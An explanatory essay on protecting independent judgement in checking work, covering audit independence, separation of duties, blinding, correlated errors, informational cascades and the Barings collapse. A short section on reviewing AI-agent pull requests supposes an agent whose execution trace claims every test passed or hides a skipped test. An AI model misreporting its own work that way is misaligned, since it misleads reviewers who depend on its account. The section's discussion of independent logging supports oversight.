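# Independent judgement in organisations: separation of duties, internal audit, information barriers, and the review of AI-produced work

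## What independent judgement is, and four ways organisations protect it

Most organisations have one person check another's work. An auditor goes over the accounts, a second examiner looks at a fingerprint, and an engineer reads a colleague's code before it goes live. Such a check is worth having only if the checker exercises independent judgement, which means that she reaches her own view on the evidence and the people whose work she is checking cannot distort it. Organisations protect that judgement mostly by limiting what the checker may do, whom she answers to, or what she knows.

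A small purchase illustrates most of the problem. A town council orders 36 chairs at £150 each. The supplier delivers 30 but invoices for 36, so the bill is £5,400 instead of £4,500. A buyer places the order, a storekeeper signs for the delivery, a manager approves the invoice, and a clerk pays it. At the end of the month, an accountant reconciles the account by comparing the payments that left the bank with the council's own records of what it bought. The storekeeper, the manager and the accountant each have a chance to catch the £900 overcharge.

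The accountant may be unable to see the fault. If her file holds only the order and the invoice, and both are for 36 chairs, the payment will match them to the penny. Or she may see the fault and prefer not to report it, because the buyer's boss is also hers or because the supplier is her brother-in-law. She can also fail without ignorance or bad faith. The file might include the storekeeper's delivery slip, with a smudged figure that could be 30 or 36. If the manager has clipped on a note saying that all 36 arrived and the invoice is fine to pay, she may look at the smudge and read 36. This is called *anchoring*, where an answer someone has already seen pulls their own answer towards it.

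A remedy for one of these failures can make another worse. For example, giving the accountant the whole file helps her see the shortfall but also shows her the manager's note.

### Independence and objectivity

Auditors distinguish independence from objectivity, though everyday speech treats them as near synonyms. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) is the professional body for people who audit the organisations they work for. Its *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines independence as "freedom from conditions that may impair" an audit department's ability to work without bias, and objectivity as "an unbiased mental attitude". Independence therefore depends on the checker's circumstances, such as who pays her, who can dismiss her, who her friends are and whether she did part of the work she is checking. The two are connected because, according to the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards*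 (2024), a well-placed audit department helps its auditors stay objective.

Independence and objectivity can exist without each other. An accountant whose brother-in-law sold the chairs is not independent, but she may still be objective and report the shortfall. The accountant who read the smudge as 36 may have been independent, with no tie to anyone involved, and still was not objective.

Organisations still write rules about ties, mainly because an outsider can observe a tie but not a state of mind. *Updating Government Auditing Standards*, from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, gives the example of an auditor enrolled in a federal loan programme for small businesses, who should not audit that programme. Enrolment is easy to establish, so the rule can be applied without guessing whether enrolment would have biased the audit. GAO also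 asks its own analysts and auditors to attest to their independence biweekly.

GAO and the IIA use the word "independence" slightly differently. GAO's *Independence*, a chapter of the "Yellow Book" of government auditing standards, applies it to both the auditor's state of mind and the auditor's ties. "Independence of mind" is close to what the IIA calls objectivity. "Independence in appearance" is the absence of circumstances that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that the auditor had been compromised. Appearance matters because an audit is useful only to people who believe it, and they too can judge only by the circumstances. The IIA's usage, with independence for the ties and objectivity for the mind, is easier to work with.

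### Four protections

One protection is *separation of duties* (auditors also write "segregation"), which means dividing a task so that no one person can both commit and conceal an error or a fraud. The University of Northern Iowa's *Segregation of Duties (SOD)*, a short guidance page, lists three jobs to keep apart: holding an asset, authorising the transactions that affect it, and recording them. The examples in *Segregation of duties*, from New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office, apply almost directly to a purchase like the chairs. Whoever orders the goods does not confirm their delivery in the accounts, and whoever can add a supplier to the system does not process invoices. A clerk who could both add suppliers and process invoices could invent a supplier and bill the council for chairs that never existed.

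This arrangement doesn't require anyone to be especially shrewd or brave. A buyer who wants to share the £900 with the supplier also needs the storekeeper's help, and the storekeeper may refuse or tell someone. The weakness is *collusion*, secret cooperation between people whose duties the organisation separated so that they would check each other. Collusion puts the divided powers back together, which is why GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards*, the 2025 edition of its "Green Book" for federal managers, say that separation cannot absolutely prevent managers from overriding controls.

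Separating powers does little for an accountant who sees the shortfall but is afraid of the buyer's boss. She needs an arrangement that splits loyalties, in which someone other than the people she checks should appoint her, set her pay and receive her report. Most of the seven threats to independence that GAO has auditors look for are problems of loyalty. The seven are self-interest, self-review, bias from political or other convictions, familiarity, undue influence, taking part in management, and structure. Undue influence includes outside interference with an auditor's appointment, pay or promotion. A structural threat arises when the audit department is in the reporting line of the area it audits. GAO also has auditors weigh the threats together, since several small threats can add up to a large one.

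*Self-review*, judging work that one produced or helped to produce, also belongs here, although the tie is to oneself. An accountant who had placed the chair order while the buyer was away would be checking her own work at the end of the month. The IIA presumes that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for within the previous twelve months. The twelve-month period seems more like a workable convention than a finding about how long people stay attached to their own work.

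Pay can bias a checker towards finding faults even if it doesn't depend on the people she checks. The IIA warns against basing an auditor's pay mainly on the opinions of the managers under audit, and it gives the same warning about measuring auditors by the number of faults they find. An accountant who earned £50 for each discrepancy would have a reason to read the smudge as 30, whatever had happened in the yard.

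None of GAO's examples under the seven headings describes an auditor whose only problem is having seen someone else's answer first. Rules about loyalty do not address that problem. The remaining protections control information instead.

An organisation can split information between its units with an *information barrier*, a set of rules and systems that stop information held by one part of the organisation from reaching another. *Compartmentalisation* gives each person only the information her own task requires, her "need to know". Suppose three firms have bid to supply the chairs. The staff who opened the bids know all three prices, but a buyer who is still haggling with one of the firms should not, since he could pass on the rivals' figures. Computer systems usually restrict information through access control, and GAO's Green Book describes systems that limit users to the functions that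 fit their responsibilities. Access control also supports the separation of duties, because a clerk who cannot open the supplier list cannot add a false name to it.

An information barrier can protect people's judgement as well as keep secrets. If the council's property department hopes to rent an empty building to the chair supplier, an accountant who doesn't know about the plan can't be lenient with the supplier's invoice to help the deal.

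*Blinding* means withholding information that could sway a judge without bearing on the question. To blind the storekeeper, the council only needs to leave the quantity blank on the delivery form, so that he has to count. He writes 30, and then he or somebody else compares the form with the order for 36. This procedure is called *sequential unmasking*, in which the judge records a finding on the evidence alone before anyone reveals further information.

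Much of the difficulty is in deciding which facts bear on the question, because a fact can bear on one question and not another. The number of chairs on the order does not affect how many are in the yard, but the council needs it to decide whether to pay the bill. The council therefore has to break the check into smaller questions and decide what the person answering each one needs to know. It can also withhold too much. A storekeeper who does not know which model the council ordered may count 30 of the wrong chair and report no problem.

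Blinding keeps the second opinion independent of the first. If the manager and the accountant have both relied on the same remark about 36 chairs, they will tend to miss the same things. Because of these *correlated errors*, the second signature adds little to the first. There are formal arguments that a checker who knows less can catch more, and the blank delivery form is a small example.

### Two purposes of limiting information

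Barriers and blinding both keep information from someone, and people easily confuse the two reasons for doing this. One is to prevent misuse of the information. GAO lists confidentiality among the objectives of information security, and access controls support it by guarding against unauthorised use, disclosure and alteration. The other reason is to keep a judgement uninfluenced. In that case, the information may be harmless or even public, and the person may be entirely honest.

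The council might withhold the same fact for both reasons. It hides each bidder's price from the other bidders so that none can undercut a rival by a pound. It may also hide the price from the panel that scores the chairs for comfort and strength, so that a low price does not make a chair seem flimsy.

One way to tell the purposes apart is to ask whether a promise would be enough. If a buyer promises not to pass on a rival's price and keeps his word, his knowing it does no harm. A panel member can sincerely promise to ignore the price, but her promise gives much less protection, because she cannot reliably tell whether the price has affected her score. Trustworthiness is therefore a poor reason for lifting a blind. Twenty years of honest service may justify letting the accountant see confidential bids, but they do not justify showing her the manager's note before she has read the slip.

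The restrictions also last for different lengths of time. A bid stays sensitive at least until the council signs a contract, and perhaps until the next round of bidding, but the panel can learn the prices as soon as it has written down its scores. An organisation that treats a blind as a form of secrecy may keep withholding information long after it could harm the judgement, and so miss whatever the panel might have noticed if it had seen everything.

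### Full access and limited access

Internal audit protects judgement by cutting the auditor's ties to what she audits while preserving her access to it. Under the 2017 definition reprinted in the IIA's comparison, an audit department's charter, its founding document, authorises access to the records, personnel and physical property relevant to its work. The GAO chapter goes further by counting outside interference with an audit's scope, or with the choice of transactions to examine, as a threat to independence. Although a storekeeper can do his count without seeing the order, an auditor who is denied the order file has good reason to examine it first.

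An auditor needs unrestricted access because she is looking for faults that somebody may be hiding, and she cannot know beforehand which paper will reveal them. The people who know the files best, and so would be best placed to choose what to withhold from her, are often the ones with something to hide. Blinding suits narrower questions, where it is clear in advance what counts as evidence, such as how many chairs there are or whether two fingerprints match. Even then, the person under review should not decide what to leave out.

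The approaches are partly compatible, because someone with full access does not have to look at everything at once. For example, an auditor with a right to the whole file can still count the chairs before she opens it.

### When an AI system does the work

Changes to software are checked much as invoices are. GAO's Green Book calls for changes to an agency's computer systems to be authorised, documented, tested and independently reviewed. Programmers commonly propose a change to code as a *pull request*, which colleagues can read, comment on and accept or refuse before the change joins the shared version. The author may be an *AI agent*, a program built on an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, such as editing files or running commands, with little direction. A *model used as a reviewer* is an AI model that receives a piece of work and returns a verdict, such as a score, a list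 of faults or a decision to accept. An *execution trace* is the log of an agent's steps, including its own account of what it did.

A reviewer who reads the trace is in much the same position as the accountant with her file. The trace may reveal that the agent skipped a test, which the finished code might not show. It may also contain the agent's statement that every test passed, and a reviewer who reads that will have an answer in mind before examining the code.

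An agent that writes its own log also combines two powers, acting and recording. A US federal computer security control on separation of duties, reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, prohibits a similar combination among people. Under it, the security staff who administer access to a system do not also administer its audit functions. A developer can apply the idea to an agent by having separate software record each command in a log that the agent cannot alter, although the commentary on those commands still comes from the agent.

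## Why a checker who knows less can catch more

A second checker is useful only for the errors that the first one misses. Suppose the council's storekeeper and accountant each overlook one short delivery in five. If their lapses are independent, they will both overlook about one short delivery in 25. If the accountant copies the storekeeper's figure, she will miss everything he misses. Real pairs of checkers fall somewhere in between, depending partly on what the second one knows about the first one's answer.

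### The chance that both checkers miss an error

Call each checker's miss rate m, and give a checker a score of 1 for missing an error and 0 for catching it. The two scores multiply to 1 only when both people miss, so the average of that product over many errors is the chance of a joint miss. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. Both averages are m, which gives m² for the first part. The covariance is the correlation between the two scores, ρ, times their standard deviations, and a score of this kind has a standard deviation of √(m(1 − m)). Therefore:

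chance that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

If each checker misses 20% of errors (m = 0.2), the chance that both miss the same error is 4% when their misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and 12% when ρ is 0.5. Three times as many errors get through in the second case, although each checker's miss rate is the same.

Dividing by m gives m + ρ(1 − m), the chance that the second checker misses an error that the first has missed. At ρ = 0.5, this is 60%. The accountant catches 80% of errors overall but only 40% of those the storekeeper missed, which are the ones the council needs her to catch.

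The same figure is the break-even point for blinding. Suppose the council hides the storekeeper's answer from the accountant, along with the papers that would reveal it. She loses some useful context and misses more errors, but her misses are now independent of his. The pair's joint miss rate is then 20% times her new miss rate, so it stays below the original 12% unless she misses at least 60% of all errors, three times her original rate.

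This calculation leaves out false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 invoices are wrong, the informed pair and the blinded pair at break-even each let six of them through. But if the informed accountant wrongly queries 2% of the sound invoices and the blinded one wrongly queries 10%, the council has to chase 95 pointless queries instead of 19. Whether that is acceptable depends on the costs of a query and an overpayment.

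Hiding the first answer also rarely brings ρ down to zero, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose one short delivery in five comes with a smudged slip. Any checker misses 60% of these deliveries and 10% of the other short ones, so the average miss rate is still 20%. Two checkers who have never met will both miss 36% of the smudged cases and 1% of the clear ones, or 8% overall, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.25. Blinding can't make a smudged slip easier to read, so the council needs a second checker who works differently, for example by counting chairs instead of reading slips.

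A different enough method could even make the correlation negative. If the second checker is strong exactly where the first is weak, they will miss the same error less often than they would if their misses were independent. If each misses 20% of errors, the lowest possible ρ is −0.25, where no error gets past both. Collusion is the opposite extreme, because two conspirators will both let their own fraud through every time.

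### Dependence levels in nuclear safety

Engineers who estimate accident risks at nuclear plants ran into the same problem, because plants often have an inspector check a technician's work. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft finalised in 1983, consider one person doing a task and another checking it. If the two are equally error-prone and fully independent, the chance that an error survives is the square of one person's error rate. Swain and Guttmann call such independence "most unusual" and consider complete dependence unusual too, though less so.

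Their method sorts dependence into five levels. N is the second person's chance of failing without any dependence, and each formula gives the second person's chance of failing once the first has failed. The last three columns convert the formulas into the terms used above, with N at 20%.

| Level | Chance that the second fails after the first has failed | That chance when N = 20% | Equivalent ρ | Both fail |
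|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 20% | 0 | 4% |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 24% | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 31% | 0.14 | 6.3% |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 60% | 0.5 | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 | 20% |

All five formulas are m + ρ(1 − m) with different values of ρ. High dependence corresponds to ρ = 0.5, which gives (1 + N)/2 when m is written as N. The pair of checkers who let 12% of errors through also has a ρ of 0.5, so a nuclear analyst would call them highly dependent.

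Swain and Guttmann say that much of the handbook's quantification is their own judgement. They did not measure the levels, and they tell analysts to use real data instead wherever it exists. Their guidance on choosing a level is still useful to anyone appointing a checker. Dependence rises when two tasks are close together in time or place, and when two people are similar in status, training and responsibility. They acknowledge that dependence can be negative, as when rivals try to catch each other out, but leave it aside because people in a plant usually cooperate. Later guidance from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has analysts identify what links two failures and then model how the first changes the conditions for the second.

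### Double-checking children's medicines

Many children's hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a child receives it, and the second nurse is supposed to work independently. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) studied whether the second check is independent in practice and whether double-checking reduces errors. Observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. They recorded whether each double-check was independent, incomplete, absent or "primed", meaning that one nurse had shared information that could influence the other. A reviewer who did not know the type of check then compared the observed doses with the patients' records to find errors.

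Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses independently double-checked 36 of them (1%). Another 92.5% got a primed check, and the remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none.

For these doses, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error with a double-check were 0.89 times the odds without one (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), which is consistent with either a modest benefit or slight harm. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

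The formula would predict this result if hearing the first nurse's answer pushes ρ close to 1. The result doesn't prove that this happened, since a second nurse who signs without looking would produce the same result, and 36 independent checks are far too few to establish whether independence would have helped. The results were more encouraging where policy left the double-check optional. Nurses did one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 0.71 times those for the doses without one. Nurses who choose to check may concentrate more on the task, or those who ask for a second opinion may also be the more careful nurses, in which case the check itself may have done little to reduce errors.

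The reasons for priming are mostly practical. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, describes primed checking as a way for nurses who are short of staff and time to satisfy a rule that two of them must sign. Some nurses also thought a second check was unnecessary when they knew the drug and the patient. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists similar obstacles, including interruptions, crowded rooms and the lack of a second nurse. An organisation that counts signatures in a hospital like this one will find almost full compliance but learn very little about whether the checks were independent.

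### When people decide in turn

Seeing other people's answers can spoil a group's judgement even when everyone in it is diligent and perfectly rational, so a primed check can fail without laziness or deference. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) demonstrated this with a simple model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, and Abhijit Banerjee independently published a related model of herd behaviour in the same year.

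Suppose council members vote aloud, one after another, on whether to buy from a new chair supplier. The chairs are equally likely to be good or bad. Each member has privately tested a chair, and each test has a 70% chance of being right. Members hear the earlier votes but not the test results behind them.

The first member votes according to her test, so the second can work out her result from her vote. If his own test agrees, he votes the same way. If it disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and he tosses a coin. If both vote to buy, the third member votes to buy whatever his own test showed, because a bad result would only cancel out the first member's good one, and the second vote would still favour buying. Later members can't work out his result from his vote, so the fourth member is in the same position as he was, and so is everyone after her. This is an *informational cascade*,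 in which people rationally ignore their own information and follow those ahead of them.

Suppose the chairs are good. The first two members both vote against them if the first gets a misleading result (30%) and the second either gets one too (30%) or gets a correct result and loses the coin toss (35%). The chance of this is 0.3 × 0.65, or 19.5%. The first two split 21% of the time, and the third member then starts afresh as if he were the first. The overall chance of a wrong cascade is therefore 0.195 / (1 − 0.21), or about 25%.

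A single member voting alone would be wrong 30% of the time. Having members vote in turn, each after hearing the earlier votes, barely improves on that, however many members there are. If 11 members wrote down their votes without hearing the others, the majority would be wrong only about 8% of the time. Even with three secret ballots, the majority would be wrong about 22% of the time, which is still better than voting in turn with any number of members.

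Each member in the queue is still right to listen, because a member who joins a cascade is wrong 25% of the time instead of 30%. The loss falls on the people after him, who never learn what his test showed, so honest and conscientious members have good reason to peek unless a rule stops them.

Bikhchandani and colleagues note that if the most accurate person in a group decides first, everyone else follows at once and the group learns nothing more, so it may be better to hear the least expert first. They also suggest that a group may do better to hide the first several choices and reveal them later. If members announced their test results instead of their votes, a long enough run of contrary results would overturn an early mistake.

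Cascades are also fragile because they reflect only the first few people's information, however many others join. A single new piece of public evidence can break one, even if it is slightly weaker than a member's own test. In one of the paper's numerical examples, where tests are 75% accurate, the chance of ending in the correct cascade rises from 81% without public evidence to 98% when an average of ten public results arrive per thousand decisions. A late check by an outsider can therefore correct a long chain of mistaken agreement, provided she reports what she found instead of following the others.

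### Rewards for agreeing with the boss

In the cascade model, people want only to be right. Employees also want to be paid, so a checker may slant her report to please whoever decides her pay. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, explains how this can happen even in a firm where nobody wants flattery.

A firm wants a worker to investigate something and report what she finds. It can't observe how hard she tries, and it may never learn the truth, so it can't pay her for being right. It can instead pay her more when her report is close to her manager's own opinion. This encourages effort, because the manager's opinion has some connection to the truth and a worker who investigates properly is more likely to match it. But if she has some idea of what the manager thinks, she can also raise her pay by moving her report towards his opinion. A larger bonus makes her work harder but also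 conform more, so her report partly repeats what the manager already thought. Prendergast finds that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay and keep its workers honest.

The council could offer the accountant a bonus whenever her figure agrees with the manager's. If she has read his note saying that 36 chairs arrived, the bonus gives her a reason to write 36. If she hasn't, and has no other clue to his view, her best guess at his figure is whatever her own investigation suggests, so an honest report also gives her the best chance of the bonus. Blinding her to his figure lets the council offer the bonus without giving her a way to earn it dishonestly, at least until she learns to guess what he usually thinks.

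Economists disagree about how far the conflict can be avoided. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a contract can be designed to induce a worker to make an effort and report truthfully. If so, careful pay design could partly replace blinding. Hiding a note from a checker is much simpler, though, and few organisations are likely to write such precise contracts for their checkers.

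### Threats that depend on not knowing

Knowing less can also help the person in charge. Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, shows that making information about a worker's performance easier to get can weaken the worker's incentive to perform, because it makes the manager's threats harder to carry out.

Suppose the council warns its chair supplier that it will lose next year's contract, worth £5,000 to the supplier, if one delivery is late. Taking proper care costs the supplier £1,000 and cuts the risk of lateness from 40% to 10%. Care therefore protects 30% of £5,000, or £1,500, which is more than it costs. Now suppose the council can easily find out why a delivery was late. Half the time it learns that the supplier is competent and was just unlucky, and by then it is in the council's interest to renew the contract. The supplier foresees this. Care now protects only £750, so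 the supplier stops taking it and deliveries are late more often.

The council has made a sensible decision each time and still ended up worse off. It had no way to commit itself in advance, and not knowing the reasons for a delay would have given it one. However, a council that doesn't know the reasons will sometimes drop a good supplier because of bad luck, so this policy would be foolish if the supplier's care made little difference to punctuality.

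Crémer's argument is more about how the person under review behaves than how accurate the reviewer is. He later extended it to honesty in *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (2010), where he finds that cutting the flow of information between the two sides can strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what he privately knows.

### Judging the work without knowing the author

Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, weigh the benefits of ignorance against its drawbacks. In their model, an evaluator forms an imperfect impression of a project's quality and then decides whether to accept it. Beforehand, she chooses between informed review, in which she can see how able the author is, and blind review, in which she can't. She cannot commit to an acceptance standard in advance, so once the project is in front of her, she makes the best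 decision she can with what she knows.

Suppose half of all chair designs come from strong designers, whose work is good 80% of the time, and half from weak ones, whose work is good 20% of the time. The evaluator's inspection is right 70% of the time. If she knows which kind of designer made a chair, she accepts a strong designer's chair even when it fails inspection, because it is still 63% likely to be good. She rejects a weak designer's chair even when it passes, because it is only 37% likely to be good. The inspection never changes her decision, so neither group of designers has a reason to make an effort.

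The example is an extreme version of what Taylor and Yildirim find. Under informed review, the evaluator is too strict with low-ability authors and too easy on high-ability ones to encourage effort from either. This can happen without prejudice, simply because she uses the odds correctly. Under blind review, everyone faces the same standard. In the example, a chair is accepted if it passes and rejected if it fails, so both kinds of designer can gain from better work.

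But the blind evaluator also makes worse decisions. She judges 70% of designs correctly, while her informed colleague judges 80% correctly by going on the designer's name alone, so she makes ten more mistakes in every hundred designs. Blind review is worthwhile only if the benefit of the extra effort it prompts outweighs the harm from those mistakes. This disadvantage shrinks as inspection becomes more reliable, because the name then adds less to what an evaluator can learn from the work itself.

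The case for blinding may be stronger if the evaluator is prejudiced. *First Impression Biases in the Performing Arts* (Droege, 2019) models auditions in which a judge is biased against one group of applicants. Above a certain level of bias, the judge herself prefers a blind audition, because it gives high-ability applicants a strong incentive to work.

CEPR's *What hiding applicant names reveals about discrimination in evaluations* (2025) describes one test of how much accuracy is lost when names are hidden. Papers submitted to a conference received both blind and non-blind scores, and the researcher followed every submission for five years to see where it was published and how often it was cited. The blind scores predicted both outcomes as well as the non-blind scores did, which is good evidence that hiding names did little to reduce accuracy at that conference. If anything, the comparison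 may have favoured the non-blind scores, since a well-known name can attract citations that the paper alone would not. But a conference paper gives reviewers a lot to read, and names may matter more when there is less of the applicant's work to judge.

### When the missing fact is the one the checker needs

The main objection to withholding information from a checker is that she often needs it. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a customer who takes his expense records to a firm that prepares tax returns. The firm knows less about the expenses than he does because it sees only what he supplies. If his records are wrong but believable, it has no way to discover the error.

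The preparer has the customer's answer but lacks the evidence, such as receipts and bank statements, that she would need to reach her own. Blinding is meant to give the checker the evidence and withhold the answer. A nurse checking a child's dose doesn't need her colleague's calculation, but she does need the prescription and usually the child's weight. Without them, she could only repeat her colleague's calculation. Withholding evidence can therefore make two checkers less independent, even though withholding conclusions makes them more so.

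Many facts are both evidence and conclusion, which makes them hard to classify. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a journal referee who learns that another journal has rejected the paper. The rejection is evidence of the paper's quality, and a referee who wanted only to make the best decision today would take it into account. But if each new referee gives weight to the last one's verdict, a good paper can become unpublishable. The author's name in Taylor and Yildirim's model is just as hard to classify.

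Sequential unmasking partly solves this problem, because the referee would learn about the rejection only after recording her own assessment. The group loses little by the delay when the later information only adds weight to one side. The method works less well when the checker needs the information to know where to look. An accountant who learns only afterwards that the supplier has a history of short deliveries may have to start again, and an organisation in a hurry may not let her.

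An organisation can test whether hiding a particular piece of information from a checker is worthwhile. The council, for example, could plant known errors among its invoices, then show the first checker's answers to some second checkers and hide them from others, much as researchers have done with fingerprint examiners. It would then compare how often each group misses the errors that the first checker missed, and how many sound invoices each group queries. If the second checkers who can't see the answers miss more of those errors than those who can, the council has hidden something they needed.

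## Barings Bank, 1995: one man trading and keeping the records

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had hidden for over two years. He ran both the trading and the paperwork at a small subsidiary, Barings Futures Singapore, so he could record a profit when he had lost money. The official inquiry's findings appeared that July in the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, presented them to Parliament the same day and put the loss at £827 million (Hansard, 1995). The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) gives a total of £927 million, which includes the cost of closing out Leeson's positions.

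### Account 88888

A trading firm's front office buys and sells. Its back office confirms each trade with the other side, settles it, and reconciles the firm's records with those of its bank and the exchange. According to the National Library Board Singapore's *Collapse of Barings*, Leeson joined Barings' back office in London as a settlements clerk in 1989, moved to Singapore in April 1992 and qualified as a trader that June. He then traded while still in charge of the back office.

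On 3 July 1992, Leeson opened account 88888 as an error account, where a firm holds unmatched trades until someone has investigated them. Within days, he had a systems consultant remove the account from the daily reports to London, according to *Not Just One Man*, a case study that draws on the inquiry report. The account stayed out of those reports until the bank collapsed.

Leeson's authorised business carried little risk. Futures contracts on the Nikkei 225, an index of Japanese shares, traded in both Osaka and Singapore, sometimes at slightly different prices. He was supposed to buy the cheaper contract, sell the more expensive one at the same time, and reverse both trades when the gap closed. In practice, he bet heavily on the direction of the market and sold options, which Barings had never allowed him to do.

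Leeson hid the results with *cross-trades*, in which one firm is both buyer and seller on the exchange floor. He traded between account 88888 and Barings' legitimate accounts at the market price, then told the settlement staff to change the prices in the firm's books. On 23 January 1995, for example, account 88888 bought 3,000 Nikkei contracts at 17,810 on the floor, but the books recorded a price of 18,815. Each point was worth ¥500 per contract, so the change moved about ¥1.5 billion of profit into a legitimate account and left a matching loss in account 88888. For 1994, Leeson reported a profit of £28.5 million when he had lost £185 million, and his managers proposed a bonus of $720,000 for him.

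The duties were not effectively separated, because the clerks who altered the prices worked for Leeson. A clerk who doubted an instruction would have had to raise it with the man who gave it. The inquiry could not establish whether Leeson acted alone, partly because legal obstacles kept some of the Singapore documents from it.

### The money from London

Leeson could hide his losses but still needed cash, because futures exchanges collect *margin*, payments that cover possible and actual losses on open positions. Most of the money came from London. By the end of 1994, Barings' London and Tokyo offices had sent Singapore $354 million, and they sent another $835 million in the next two months. The Independent put the total at £760 million, more than twice the bank's capital.

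The Singapore office's requests for money divided it between clients' trades and Barings' own. From November 1994, the two amounts were usually identical, which staff in London knew could not be right. The group treasurer told the inquiry that he had blamed the matching amounts on poor bookkeeping. In February 1995, a senior settlements clerk discovered that his counterpart in Singapore knew the total needed each day and made up the individual figures to fit it.

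Managers in London generally believed they were lending to clients. They had apparently advanced over £300 million against about £31 million of collateral, yet the credit committee never formally reviewed the loans. Comparing the advances with individual clients' balances would have exposed the gap without access to account 88888, but nobody did this.

On 11 January 1995, the Singapore exchange wrote to the subsidiary about a shortfall of roughly $116 million in account 88888. Simon Jones, a director of the subsidiary, let Leeson draft the reply. Accountancy Age's *JDS reprimands Barings' FD* (2002) reports that a disciplinary tribunal later severely reprimanded Jones, holding him ultimately responsible for reviewing the subsidiary's internal controls.

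### The audit that changed nothing

Barings' internal auditors had found the underlying weakness in August 1994. They called Leeson's two roles "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he stop supervising the back office, signing cheques, and signing off the reconciliations with the exchange and with the bank. Jones told them that Leeson would do so immediately. Leeson kept all four duties, and no senior manager in London checked.

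The auditors also wanted an experienced person to run the back office, but managers replied that there was too little work for a full-time treasury and risk manager. According to The Independent, the group auditor, James Baker, wrote that keeping Leeson as long as possible could maintain the bank's profitability. Baker had seen that Leeson could override the controls, but he seems to have accepted the profits those controls were supposed to verify.

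The auditors' reporting line, a central problem at the telecoms company WorldCom in 2002, seems to have mattered less at Barings than the failure to act on the auditors' advice. Acting on it might have saved the bank. At the end of 1994, the hidden losses were just over £200 million and the group's recorded capital was about £350 million, so the Reserve Bank of Australia thinks Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the losses then. But a new head of the back office would still have had to challenge the bank's star trader, and managers in London had already explained away irregularities stranger than an unfamiliar account.

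### Keeping four jobs apart

Barings broke the rule that different people should handle authorisation, custody, recording and reconciliation. Leeson decided on trades, signed cheques, controlled the entries in the books and approved the reconciliations that should have exposed false entries. The fraud would have been harder if someone who did not answer to him had done any one of these jobs.

In 1987, the computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson turned the rule into a model for computer security. Military security had concentrated on who may read a secret, but they argued that businesses usually care more about who may change a record, and how. *Security within financial information systems* (de Koning, 1995), an auditor's account of the model, gives the example of a storekeeper entering a delivery. He has to update the inventory file, but his employer also uses that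 file to check on him, so he should never be able to edit it directly. Instead, he uses a program that compares his entry with the purchase order and logs what he did.

Clark and Wilson call such a change a *well-formed transaction*. It goes through a program that somebody has certified as keeping the records consistent. Each permission is a triple of a user, a program and the data the program may change for that user. The storekeeper might be allowed to run the receiving program on the inventory file, and a clerk to run the payment program on the supplier accounts. The organisation assigns permissions so that nobody can complete a purchase alone, and whoever certifies a program may not run it.

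A system like this would have hampered Leeson at two points. If the settlement staff had tried to overwrite a price, a program would have compared it with the exchange's record, and if a trader had asked for an account to be removed from a report, someone else would have had to certify the change. But de Koning points out that the security officers who administer the permissions can end up with too much power, and he thinks it is not easy to restrict these officers or regularly review their logs. Users may also be able to bypass the certified programs by reaching the data through a general-purpose database tool.

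The current US federal version is AC-5, a control in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue. It requires an organisation to document which duties need separating and to set access rights that keep them apart. NIST adds in its commentary that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to check all of them together. Account 88888, for instance, was an error account in Barings' own system and a client account in the exchange's.

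An organisation can test its separation of duties before a fraud occurs. New Zealand's Serious Fraud Office suggests analysing user permissions to find anyone who can perform several functions that should be separate, and a developer can do the same with an AI agent's permissions. The agency also suggests confirming that nobody can bypass the separation under pressure or coercion. This second test would have been useful at Barings, where the office's general manager was the main opponent of separating duties.

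Outside auditors also check whether duties are separated. In the United States, auditors of many listed companies report on *internal control over financial reporting*, the procedures meant to keep significant errors out of the published accounts. The relevant standard, AS 2201, allows for small companies that have too few accounting staff to separate every duty, and has the auditor judge whether their alternative controls work. Barings' managers also argued that there was too little work for another person, but they put no effective alternative in place. Their Singapore auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had still called the subsidiary's controls satisfactory for 1994, which Clarke found hard to reconcile with the missing separation.

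### The price of a partner

De Koning qualifies the case for separation with the words "collusion disregarded", and NIST says AC-5 is meant to reduce the risk of abuse that doesn't involve collusion. Separation therefore works better when it is harder for a fraudster to recruit a partner.

The economist Jean Tirole analysed this problem in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to monitor a worker. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the worker wants to hide. She can suppress the proof but can't fabricate it, and the worker can bribe her to stay quiet. To keep her honest, the owner has to make reporting worth at least as much to her as the largest bribe the worker would pay.

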